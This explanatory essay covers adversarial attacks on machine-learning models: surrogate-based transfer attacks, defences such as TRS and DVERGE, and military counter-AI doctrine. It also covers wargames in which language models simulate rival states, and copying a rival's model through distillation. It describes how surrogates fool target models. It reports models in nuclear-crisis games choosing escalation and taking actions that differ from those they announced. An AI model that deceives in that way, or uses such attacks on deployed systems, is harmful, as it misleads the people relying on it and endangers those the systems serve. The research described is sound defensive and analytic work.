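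An attacker who has the model itself can find such an alteration most easily, by calculating how much each pixel of an image affects the model's error and changing the pixels accordingly. Owners can prevent this by keeping the model secret. A company that sells access to its model still has to answer outsiders' requests, but it can limit how many. An army's target-recognition system takes no requests from the enemy.

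An attacker can get around this secrecy by training a surrogate, its own model for the same task. It looks for inputs that fool the surrogate and presents them to the target. If they fool the target too, the attack has transferred. The attacker needs no contact with the target until the attack itself. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, consider this the most realistic and threatening way to attack a model with adversarial examples.

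Nicolas Papernot and colleagues showed early on, in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), that the method works against commercial systems. They trained surrogates on the answers of models hosted by Amazon and Google. After 800 queries, their deceptive inputs fooled the Amazon model 96 per cent of the time and the Google model 89 per cent. The surrogate does not have to be the same kind of model as the target. According to *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), neural networks and logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, could each stand in for every type of model tested except decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no questions. Unlike a model built to copy a rival's skills, a surrogate only has to share the target's weaknesses.

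In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the American research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues tested how much an attacker loses by not having the real model. They took a small image-recognition model that was right 73 per cent of the time and attacked it five times, each time with different knowledge.

| What the attacker knew | Model's accuracy under attack |
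|---|---|
| The model itself | 8% |
| Its training data and its design | 10% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

Keeping everything secret therefore reduced the model's loss only to 55 percentage points, from 65 when the attacker knew everything. But these results probably overstate what an attacker could do. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the images in the collection were very alike, so a surrogate trained on some of them may have closely resembled the original. The attacker could also alter every pixel, which with an enemy's camera would require breaking into the computer behind it.

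### Why a deceptive input transfers

*TRS* (2021), whose title stands for "Transferability Reduced Smooth", ties transfer to two properties of the models. One is the similarity of their gradients. For a given image, the gradient of a model's loss is a list with one number per colour value of each pixel, giving how fast the loss rises as that value increases. Taken together, these numbers point in the direction in which a small change to the image raises the loss fastest. If *g*₁ and *g*₂ are two models' gradients for the same image, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

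*S* = (*g*₁ · *g*₂) / (|*g*₁| |*g*₂|)

When *S* is 1, the change that most harms one model also most harms the other. When *S* is 0, the gradients are perpendicular, and a very small change in the worst direction for one model barely changes the other's loss.

The other property is smoothness, which is how slowly the gradient changes from one image to a similar one. A model is *β*-smooth if its gradients at any two images differ by at most *β* times the distance between the images, so a smaller *β* means a smoother model. Smoothness matters because the gradient at the original image describes only the effect of very small changes to it. In a rough model, the gradient may point in a different direction by the time the attacker has made the full change. Two rough models can therefore have perpendicular gradients almost everywhere and still fail on the same altered images.

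*TRS* combines the two properties in a limit on how often an attack can push both models into the same chosen wrong answer:

*P*(transfer) ≤ (*ξ*₁ + *ξ*₂) / (*ℓ* − *εB*(1 + √((1 + *S*)/2)) − *βε*²)

Here *ξ*₁ and *ξ*₂ are the models' average losses on ordinary images, *ε* is the largest change the attacker may make, and *B* is the greatest length of either gradient. *S* is now the highest similarity for any image. The remaining term, *ℓ*, measures how far the models are from giving the wrong answer before the attack. The formula holds only if the denominator is positive, which requires *ε* to be small.

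Suppose, for illustration, that *ξ*₁ + *ξ*₂ = 0.3, *ℓ* = 5, *εB* = 2 and *βε*² = 0.5. If the gradients point the same way, at most 60 per cent of attacks can transfer. If they are perpendicular, the limit falls to 28 per cent. But if the models are also rougher, so that *βε*² = 0.9, the limit rises to 44 per cent.

*TRS* also derives a minimum share of attacks that must transfer between two smooth models with similar gradients. This minimum rises as the gradients become more similar. Nobody can check the highest gradient similarity over all possible images for a large model, so these formulas are more useful for showing a developer what to change than for predicting how many attacks will succeed.

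### How a shared defence makes models alike

The usual defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, which adds altered images with their correct labels to the training data. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found that this also makes a model a better surrogate. They prepared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of 36 image classifier designs. They then used four small models of each kind to design deceptive images and tested these images on eight larger models of each kind. The table gives the larger models' average accuracy on these images. Lower accuracy means that more attacks transferred.

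| | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained surrogates | 13% | 27% |
| Ordinary surrogates | 48% | 33% |

Adversarially trained models held up fairly well against images designed to fool ordinary models, but very badly against images designed to fool other adversarially trained models. Awad and colleagues suggest that the training leads different models to rely on similar features of an image, which become a shared weakness. Rivals who each adopt the best-known defence could therefore end up with good stand-ins for each other's systems without trying to copy them.

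Fenaux and colleagues tested nine attacks on 181 models and allowed much smaller changes to the images. They also found that defended models are the best surrogates for attacking defended models. On a set of small photographs, the defended models misclassified 12 per cent of images without any attack. This rose to 15 per cent when the attacker used ordinary surrogates and to 21 per cent with a typical defended one. The strongest attack added 17 percentage points, while every attack that used an ordinary surrogate added less than 5. Earlier tests had used only ordinary surrogates, so they made defended models look safer than they were.

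The two studies' results conflict for ordinary targets. Awad and colleagues found that defended surrogates worked better against these too. In Fenaux and colleagues' experiment, ordinary targets misclassified 77 per cent of images designed on ordinary surrogates but only 27 per cent of those designed on a typical defended one. The studies used different attacks and different limits on the changes, and either difference could explain the conflict.

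Work from 2026 gives more reason to distrust the exact figures. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, point out that the field has no standard way of evaluating such attacks, which can bias comparisons between them. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that the common test with a single ordinary surrogate can overestimate transfer, because a high success rate may come from the choice of surrogate. The surrogate and the target can also prepare images differently, and if the target smooths away the details an attack relies on, the attack loses much of its effect.

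### Training models not to share weaknesses

Some researchers have tried to make models fail on different inputs. They combine the models into an ensemble, a group that answers together, so that an attacker has to fool several at once. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019), Pang and colleagues added a term to the training goal that rewards models for differing from each other. Five models trained this way classified 93.8 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 93.6 per cent for five trained as usual. Their accuracy was 58 per cent instead of 42 under one type of attack, and 44 instead of 37 under another.

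*DVERGE* (2020), funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, targets the weaknesses more directly. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) explains the method. Suppose an ensemble contains models 1 and 2. The researchers slightly alter a picture of a truck so that model 1 encodes it much as it would encode a cat. They then train model 2 to label this picture as a truck, so that it learns not to rely on the details that mislead model 1. They train model 1 the same way, using pictures that mislead model 2.

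*TRS* builds on the theory above and penalises pairs of models when their gradients are far from perpendicular and when the models are rough near the training images. The table compares the methods by the ensemble's accuracy when an attacker with full access refines each deceptive image over 50 steps.

| Training method | Digits, smaller change | Digits, larger change | Photographs, smaller change | Photographs, larger change |
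|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues' method | 4.5% | 1.0% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| *DVERGE* | 69.2% | 28.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| Perpendicular gradients only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| *TRS* | 93.0% | 85.1% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

Perpendicular gradients without smoothness gave no protection, as the theory would suggest. *TRS* did best in these tests, although it was weaker than *DVERGE* against a simpler, one-step attack on photographs. *TRS* describes the loss of accuracy on ordinary images as negligible. If that holds more widely, systems could differ with little loss of accuracy, as the argument for divergence requires. But the protection is much weaker on photographs than on handwritten digits, and real surveillance images are harder than either.

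The gains also shrink when attackers try harder. Pang and colleagues measured 44 per cent accuracy for their training method under one type of attack. *TRS* reported 9 per cent for the same method under the same type of attack, though the two tests differed in their details. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which examines this method among others, explains that an attacker who knows the defence can make many small improvements, each worth a few percentage points. Together these may bring an already low accuracy close to zero. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) combined several different defences and found that an attacker who knew about them could defeat the combination. Some of the deceptive inputs worked against more than one defence, so the variety added little.

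These methods are also difficult to apply to rivals because all the models are trained together, and each model's training depends on the others. A developer who wanted to use them to avoid a rival's weaknesses would need the rival's model or a surrogate for it. With a surrogate, the developer would have to imitate the rival's model before making its own model different.

Developers who work separately can still build systems with the same weaknesses. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether ordinary programs written separately would fail independently. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide, using simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million test cases. Most of the programs were very reliable,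 but several failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Some cases were harder than others, and different programmers made mistakes on the same ones. AI developers often share training data and methods as well as the task, so they have even less reason to expect independent failures.

Zhang and colleagues give a more recent example involving different sensors. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a camera, radar and a laser-based sensor. Two of the three systems failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. This is weaker evidence than Knight and Leveson's experiment, because the software that combined the sensors' data was also at fault. It changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times in the last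 5.6 seconds before the crash, and each time it discarded its record of her movement.

### Counter-AI in doctrine and in exercises

The Chinese military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has made the defeat of enemy AI part of its doctrine. According to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, it divides the enemy's AI into three targets:

- Data. Troops feed the enemy's systems false or corrupted information, or use coatings and emitters to make one vehicle look like another to cameras, radar and heat sensors.
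- Algorithms. Specialists craft inputs that exploit a model's weak spots, or troops move in ways that do not fit the patterns it has learned.
- Computing power. Forces destroy data centres and communication links, or flood the area with electromagnetic noise so that the enemy's computers waste their capacity on it.

*PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, recommends attacking all three at once. A stand-in would be most useful against algorithms. PLA analysts urge planners to test how enemy algorithms make decisions, but Defense One does not report that the PLA has built stand-ins for American systems.

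The PLA has also practised some of this. Defense One describes a night exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, in which the Blue Force fired at what seemed to be the Red Force's artillery. Many of the targets were decoy guns or devices that imitated the signatures of real units, and they misled Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting. Firing also revealed Blue's positions. When Blue began to move, officials halted the exercise and announced that Blue had already lost more than half of its fire units.

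The exercise is limited evidence about AI. Both sides were Chinese, and the explanation comes from the winning commander. Nothing in the account shows that gunners without AI would have done better against the same decoys. In a separate case from August 2023, an air force drone regiment added real and fake targets to its training so that pilots would learn to tell them apart.

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 public requests by the PLA for AI-related products and services from 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting more than buying finished equipment. Many were for systems that would offset American strengths, for example by detecting US naval forces on and under the sea. Probasco and colleagues recommend that the United States respond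 by investing in deception and in ways to defeat sensors.

Smaller countries may prefer to counter a rival's AI than to copy it. An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, argues that Australia cannot match Chinese or American spending and should focus on breaking its adversaries' AI. It proposes two tactics, one targeting AI's dependence on data and the other its predictability.

The best-known American programmes are mainly defensive. DARPA's GARD programme worked on making AI robust to deceptive inputs. TrojAI, run by the intelligence agencies' research organisation, IARPA, looked for ways to detect backdoors, which are hidden faults planted in a model to make it misbehave when a particular signal appears. Both programmes date from 2019 and have probably ended, since such programmes seldom last much more than five years. In 2025 DARPA announced SABER, which is meant to set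 up a team that attacks American battlefield AI to find its weaknesses before an enemy does.

There is much less public evidence of this being used in war. A former leader of the CIA's digital transformation writes in The Cipher Brief that attackers have already exploited some weaknesses in AI systems, and quotes government researchers who said in 2024 that the available defences "lack robust assurances". But the essay's military example, a drone that mistakes enemy vehicles for civilian infrastructure because of a pattern on them, is imaginary. Defense One reports that deception has become more important in Ukraine, where sensors cover much of the battlefield, but gives no example of an army fooling an enemy's model with inputs designed on a stand-in.

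### Attacks in the field

RAND's study gives some reasons why such cases may be rare. Zhang and colleagues designed printed patterns to disrupt three recognition models, using full knowledge of the models to give the attack its best chance. They attached the patterns to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet as it drove through woodland and desert. When they inserted the patterns into images on a computer, the models detected almost nothing. In the real footage, the patterns caused errors at low altitude but stopped working above roughly 100 feet, because the camera could no longer capture them clearly.

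Military aircraft often watch from much further away. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a pattern would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at such distances, so it could protect only targets that rarely move. The attacker also cannot control the angle from which the enemy looks.

They add that even a pattern that worked 99 per cent of the time would not hide a moving vehicle from video. At 30 frames per second, the model would still identify the vehicle correctly about once every 3.3 seconds, frequently enough to track it. But this calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a pattern that fools the model in one will probably fool it in the next, and the gaps between correct identifications could be much longer.

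Zhang and colleagues also studied radar that produces images of the ground. In a simulation, reflectors on vehicles reduced a recognition model's score from 57 to 32 out of 100. After the researchers retrained the model on images with reflectors, the score rose to 56. Reflectors also show up as bright spots, which could lead the other side to take a closer look. Electronic transmitters can put false information into a radar image that deceives human analysts as well as AI, so an attacker who has them gains little by designing signals that fool only AI.

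Simpler methods sometimes work better, even against AI. A speaker-recognition model correctly identified 82 per cent of voice recordings. Ordinary static reduced this to 56 per cent, while a calculated attack, originally designed for a different kind of speech model, reduced it only to 70 per cent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. They think this could change, and their sources date from 2022 or earlier.

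The study deliberately leaves out decoys, so it doesn't contradict the PLA's confidence in them. A decoy gun works because it looks like a gun to a camera, and a decoy emitter works because it sends the signal that the enemy expects from a real unit. Armies can use both without knowing anything about the enemy's model, so they don't need a surrogate. They were hiding guns and building false ones long before such models existed. The practical obstacles that RAND found apply to attacks that exploit errors specific to a model.

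### When difference protects

Making a model different can protect it against inputs designed on a surrogate, depending on what differs, but it does little against a convincing decoy. Two models with nothing else in common will both identify an inflatable gun as a gun if each has learned correctly what guns look like.

In RAND's laboratory test, differences in design or training images protected the target only a little. Blurring the surrogate's training images, to imitate a rival with a different camera, raised the target's accuracy under attack from 18 to 20 per cent. Differences in the data mattered much more for radio signals. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel Effects on Surrogate Models of Adversarial Attacks against Wireless Signal Classifiers*, simulated a device that uses a neural network to decide whether a radio channel is free. An attacker trained a surrogate on the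 same broadcasts but received them at another location, where distance and obstacles distorted them differently, and this severely limited how well attacks transferred. A system with a conventional design may therefore still be hard to imitate if its sensors receive something that the rival cannot collect.

Deliberately making a model different from the enemy's copy can make it less accurate. Zhang and colleagues considered an army that trains several models on separate parts of its data, uses one, and keeps the others in reserve in case the enemy steals it. With the data split three ways, each model was weaker. Under a surrogate attack, these models were right 10 to 12 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for one model trained on all the data. Scrambling the pixels in a way the enemy could not easily reproduce made attacks much less effective, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary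 images by about 20 per cent. Either method makes sense only if the threat is serious enough to justify a worse system.

Fenaux and colleagues calculated what it is worth to keep a difference secret. Their game resembles the earlier one with two designs, but uses measured error rates. The defender chooses a defended or an ordinary model, and the attacker chooses which kind to use as a surrogate. For one of the strongest attacks, on a large collection of photographs, the defender's error rates were:

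| | Defended target | Ordinary target |
|---|---|---|
| Defended surrogate | 36.4% | 34.8% |
| Ordinary surrogate | 30.0% | 58.2% |

In equilibrium, the defender uses the ordinary model about 22 per cent of the time and the attacker uses an ordinary surrogate about 5 per cent, which gives an average error rate of 36.1 per cent. If the defender has to announce its choice, it always uses the defended model, and the error rate is 36.4 per cent. Secrecy therefore lowers the error rate by about a third of a percentage point. Across all 18 combinations of attack and image collection, it never lowered the rate by much more than one point, and in seven it made no difference. The defender gains so little because the ordinary model does much worse than the defended one if the attacker guesses correctly. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that secrecy might help more if the defender could choose among several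 good defences, but they did not test this.

Using different kinds of sensor is more promising, because it can help against decoys as well as adversarial examples. A printed pattern that confuses a camera has no effect on radar, and a painted wooden gun gives off no engine heat. The attacker must then deceive several sensors at once. Zhang and colleagues recommend this defence, provided the software combines the sensors' evidence more carefully than Uber's did. Camouflage sellers are responding to the use of several sensors. According to Defense One, the Chinese company Huaqin Technology markets a product that hides radar, infrared and visual signatures together.

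## Simulating how the rival will decide

A decoy gun works only if the enemy fires at it. In the exercise at Zhurihe, Blue's sensors mistook decoys for artillery, and Blue then chose to shoot. A surrogate for Blue's recognition model might have predicted the mistake, but to predict the decision to shoot, Red would have needed a model of how Blue's commanders decide, or of the software that advises them.

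Defense One (2025) reports that US Indo-Pacific Command already uses a large language model to assess courses of action, and that Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft are building a system called Thunderforge for the command. An opponent with a good copy of such a model could describe a situation to it and see which course of action it recommends.

This plan has two difficulties. First, people can overrule the adviser. For *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched *PLA Daily* for articles that explicitly leave the final decision to a human commander, and found 45 from 2018 and 153 from 2025. But the newspaper shows only the official position, and American analysts whom Lim discusses suspect that China's leaders want AI to make up for weak officers.

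A copy also needs the same information as the original. Lim argues that Chinese officers who have watched their superiors disappear in purges will exaggerate their units' readiness, and that software which relies on their reports will inherit the exaggeration. A foreign analyst who ran a perfect copy on accurate data would then get different advice than the Chinese commander gets. Lim has not seen the systems and infers this from the officers' incentives. He expects the problem to be much smaller in software that works mainly from sensor data.

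### How such a simulation works

Analysts who want to simulate a rival state begin with its goals. They decide how much influence each of its institutions has, and set a penalty for actions that could widen the conflict. Then they choose a program to pick the actions, and ask experts whether the result resembles the real state.

In an invented example, a simulated Russia can either seize a Norwegian patrol vessel or block its way. Three institutions rate each option from 0 to 10. The analysts multiply each rating by the institution's weight, add the results and subtract a penalty for the danger of escalation.

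| | President (weight 0.5) | Defence ministry (0.3) | Foreign ministry (0.2) | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seize | 7 | 9 | 2 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Block | 6 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 4.7 |

The simulated state blocks the vessel. Suppose Norway then fires a shot, and the analysts raise the defence ministry's weight to 0.4. Seizing now scores 3.5 and blocking 5.2, so the choice stays the same, and it would take six such increases to change it.

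An agent trained by trial and error would learn to maximize this total over a whole game. A language model that receives the weights as written instructions may follow them only loosely, and it draws on its training to fill in whatever the analysts left out. Both are attractive because they can play far more often than people can. The technical lead of a project on AI for wargames at Johns Hopkins APL (2025), an American research laboratory, describes officers who play through three plans for their commander, and imagines an AI doing the same with thousands of variations.

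### Two wargames at George Mason University

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game that used a scheme of this kind. In November 2025, the university's National Security Institute brought together fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries to play against a Russia run by an off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT 4.0.

The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard, with an escort from its Northern Fleet. The game lasted five turns. The attachés had 30 minutes to agree on a response by majority. If they failed, the alliance did nothing that turn, though individual countries could still act. ChatGPT received the same deliberately incomplete information and had to make one decision for Russia each turn. A gamemaster checked its decisions for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

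The instructions gave the greatest weight to Putin's regime and smaller weights to other institutions, including the domestic security service and the foreign intelligence service. The defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1 if NATO used force, and so did the foreign ministry's if diplomatic protests grew. The escalation penalty was the average of the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home.

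The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia assessed the result and recognised the simulated Russia's preference for ambiguous, deniable actions. When Norway tried to board the platform, ChatGPT sent armed coast guard vessels to block it, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged video footage that made the boarding look like aggression. It also ordered underwater operations that nobody could trace to Russia. This split the attachés. Some wanted to press on, while others feared losing the public argument.

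But the specialists found ChatGPT's Russia too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or acted out of proportion. One specialist said that the real Russia often treats escalation as a repeated game of chicken, in which each side expects the other to swerve first, and that ChatGPT hardly ever played this way. ChatGPT raised the pressure step by step, sometimes with little regard to what NATO had done. The 0.1 adjustments made no meaningful difference. Its plans also ran without the delays, corruption and false reports that hamper real Russian operations.

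Wolfe attributes much of this to the instructions. The penalty encouraged caution, and none of the weights represented humiliation, paranoia or Putin's personal appetite for risk. The instructions also left out Russian military intelligence, which runs many of the country's most aggressive covert operations. Wolfe's other explanation is that language models learn from a broad range of writing and tend towards reasonable, consensus answers.

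ChatGPT also made plain mistakes. It offered Poland better terms for liquefied gas that Russia does not sell to Poland. It justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" with a 1974 treaty on safety at sea, but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the treaty does not provide for such zones.

The assessment shows only that experts found some of the behaviour plausible. Nobody can check what Russia would have done, and no human team played Russia in the same game for comparison. The specialists also complained that ChatGPT rarely explained why it preferred one action to another. Without those reasons, it is harder to predict whether a choice would change in a different situation.

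The institute's earlier game reversed the roles. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes the game, a simulated crisis in the Taiwan Strait held in December 2023. Two versions of a US National Security Council committee, one made up of people and the other run by GPT-4, faced the same events. A human team played China against each separately. The human committee threatened force, launched cyber operations and escorted ships through a Chinese blockade. GPT-4 mostly sought talks and tried to limit the confrontation. China backed down against the human committee, but against GPT-4 it attacked the islands of Kinmen and Matsu in preparation for an invasion of Taiwan.

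This comparison is weaker than it looks because there was only one game of each kind, and the players who ran China overheard some of the human committee's discussions. It still helps to interpret the later game. The simulated Russia's caution could have come entirely from the escalation penalty, but GPT-4 was also cautious when given only the scenario and the rules. Jaffer and Jones could not tell whether GPT-4's caution came from its training data, its built-in safeguards or the wording of the instructions.

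### Virtual commanders and virtual presidents

The Chinese military has not fought a major war since 1979, so it relies heavily on practice against imitation enemies. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Learning Warfare from the Laboratory*, it maintains "blue forces" that imitate likely opponents, above all the United States and its allies. Since 2017 it has held contests between AI systems in computer wargames, and better AI players make better simulated enemies. The wargaming system War Skull, whose second version dates from 2020, adapts its strategy to different adversaries, although it is uncertain how well this carries over to real combat (Defense One, 2025).

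The best-known Chinese system of this type imitates China's own generals. Chen reports in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* that a team led by the engineer Jia Chenxing at the National Defence University built a "virtual commander" that directs all branches of the armed forces in simulated wars. It has no authority outside the laboratory. EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World’s 1st Virtual Military Commander* adds that it stands in for human commanders, who are too few to take part in every simulation. Its default personality is calm and unemotional, but the researchers can make it fight aggressively, like Peng Dehuai, who commanded Chinese forces in the Korean War, or more carefully, like Lin Biao. They also limited its memory so that it forgets things as a person would.

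The same method could imitate a foreign general, given enough information about him, but neither article reports that the researchers have tried. Both articles are press accounts, so they deserve some caution. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* disputes an earlier story in Chen's newspaper, the *South China Morning Post*, about another Chinese military research paper.

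In January 2025, the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had spent two years developing a chatbot that lets analysts talk to virtual presidents and prime ministers. The report, reprinted in The Star as *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), describes the chatbot as an addition to the agency's older practice of writing profiles of leaders from secret and public information. GZERO Media's *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders* notes that the CIA did not disclose what technology the chatbot uses. Neither account includes any evidence of how well the virtual leaders predict the real ones.

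### Three models in a nuclear crisis

Much more is publicly known about how language models predict each other. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games in which two models played the leaders of two nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of different models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 329 turns.

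Each turn, both models assessed the situation and their opponent, forecast the opponent's next action, announced an action, and then chose their real one, which could be different. Neither saw the other's current choice before making its own. They picked from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave each option a value, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions of the options. Nuclear moves carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that made them more extreme than the model intended.

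The win counts in the table exclude games against copies. The bottom row shows how far the opponent's actions exceeded the forecast on average, so a positive number means the model predicted too much restraint.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Games won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Actions that matched the announcement | 72% | 75% | 50% |
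| Forecasts within 50 points | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| Average forecast error, in points | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Opponent's action minus forecast | −6 | +43 | −55 |

Payne considers the forecasts generally accurate, but the measure allows large errors at the lower end of the scale. Comprehensive sanctions score 30 and a full-scale conventional assault scores 80, so a model that forecast sanctions and faced an assault would still have been within 50 points. The figures are also hard to judge without knowing how well a crude rule, such as expecting the opponent to repeat its last move, would have done.

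The models were much more warlike than the simulated governments at George Mason. In 95 per cent of games, at least one side took a step that ranked at or above limited nuclear use, though some of these steps were threats. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated lesser nuclear moves by GPT-5.2. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 options.

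Some of this may come from the rules. The side that took the more extreme action usually gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Payne also cites earlier wargames in which language models were more aggressive than human experts. So the caution seen in the George Mason games is not a general trait of language models, and the behaviour of a rival simulated with one will depend on the model and the rules.

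### Mirror-imaging by people and by machines

Intelligence analysts have long worried about mirror-imaging, the error of assuming that an opponent reasons as you do. Jaffer and Jones raise this concern about their own game, because the players who decided that China would attack Taiwan's islands were Americans. The players may have attributed to China an American idea of how to respond to weakness.

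A simulation run on a planner's own language model can go wrong in the same way, with the model's habits replacing the analyst's. An article in War on the Rocks warns that AI players may have biases from their design or training data, and that they routinely answer with high confidence. The planner could then mistake the model's habits for knowledge about the rival.

Payne's games contain some evidence of this. He described one leader, President Alpha, as cautious and deliberate, and the other, Premier Beta, as dramatic, cunning and willing to take risks. Each model played both leaders in different games, and Payne reports that its distinctive behaviour persisted in either role. He uses this to argue that the models were not just acting out the Cold War. It is also a problem for anyone who wants to simulate Putin or Xi, because a short description of a leader did not override a model's usual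 behaviour. Wolfe recommends much more detailed profiles, including personal triggers and attitudes to risk, but has not yet tested them.

Models may also project their own habits onto the opponent. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and usually did what it had announced. Claude often went further than it had announced once a crisis turned nuclear, and GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration". Payne calls that explanation projection because he reads Claude's behavior as deliberate.

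The forecast errors only partly fit that explanation. GPT-5.2 predicted too much restraint from others, and Gemini, which was more aggressive, predicted too much aggression. But Claude was about as aggressive as Gemini on average, and its forecasts had almost no bias in either direction. GPT-5.2 may also have underestimated its opponents' aggression simply because they were unusually aggressive. Separating these explanations would require giving several models the same opponent, with the same record, and checking whether each model's forecast resembled what it would have done itself.

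### When both sides use similar models

If the rival's adviser resembles one's own model, mirror-imaging stops being an error. The analyst can ask the model what it would do and expect much the same answer from the rival's adviser. But even an identical copy would sometimes be wrong, because language models usually choose their answers partly at random. Suppose the adviser recommends a blockade 60 per cent of the time, talks 30 per cent and an air strike 10 per cent. A single run of the copy would match a single run of the original only 46 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). An analyst who ran the copy many times and always predicted its most frequent answer would be right 60 per cent of the time.

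Payne did not test whether models forecast their own copies better than they forecast others, and he reports each model's errors over all its games together. In his three games between copies, Claude against Claude ended after 7 turns and Gemini against Gemini after 9, both with rapid nuclear escalation. GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 lasted the full 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Similarity between rivals therefore does not seem to lead to either peace or war by itself, but the evidence is very thin because each model played only one such game, each in a different scenario.

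Similar models may also share blind spots. Payne's models came from three companies, and none of them ever made a concession, at least under the rules of his games. A planner who used any of the three to simulate the Cuban missile crisis would probably not have foreseen that Khrushchev would withdraw his missiles. Checking the result with a second company's model would not have helped, and models from different companies often share other errors. If two governments relied on such models, each might conclude that the other would never back down, and so see little point in offering it a way out. None of these studies tested what human leaders would do with the models' advice.

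A state that expects its rival to simulate it has a reason to depart from its past behaviour. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* recommends this to the United States and its allies. It argues that Chinese planning software depends on patterns in past behaviour, so unpredictable manoeuvres would make its forecasts unreliable and force China to rely on commanders with little experience of war. No test supports this argument, which also assumes that the software can't adapt quickly.

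Payne's games offer some indirect evidence that a sudden change may work better than constant unpredictability, because the opponent has first learned to expect something else. In one game with a 20-turn deadline, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns. Gemini then forecast that GPT-5.2 would make an all-out conventional effort, but GPT-5.2 chose a series of nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war, and won. Gemini behaved erratically throughout the tournament and won only 4 of its 12 games against other models. But Payne cannot say whether GPT-5.2 planned the surprise or reacted to the deadline, and an opponent that thinks one step further may expect a surprise.

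The trick would also be hard to repeat. A government that often acted out of character would soon have a reputation for it. Enemies would find its attacks hard to predict, but allies would be just as unsure whether it would keep its promises.

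## Copying a rival's model through its answers

A company that cannot see inside a rival's model can still ask it questions, collect the answers and train its own model to give similar ones. Engineers call this distillation, with the rival's model as the teacher and the company's own model as the student. Attackers build surrogate models in much the same way, but a company that distils a rival's model usually wants a product it can sell.

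Leading developers also routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The current dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of that competitor's terms of service.

### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the student's developer can see all the teacher's probabilities, the student can learn from them directly. A common measure of how far it still has to go is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

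*L* = Σ *p*(*v*) × ln(*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*))

Here *p*(*v*) is the teacher's probability for token *v*, *q*(*v*) is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The loss is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every token.

Suppose a text about a feverish patient breaks off after "the likeliest cause is", and only three words could come next.

| Next word | Teacher | Student before training | Student after some training |
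|---|---|---|---|
| influenza | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| bronchitis | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| pneumonia | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Before training, the loss is 0.6 × ln 3 + 0.3 × ln 1 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.50, and afterwards it is 0.04. The developer trains the student to reduce this loss at every position in a large collection of texts.

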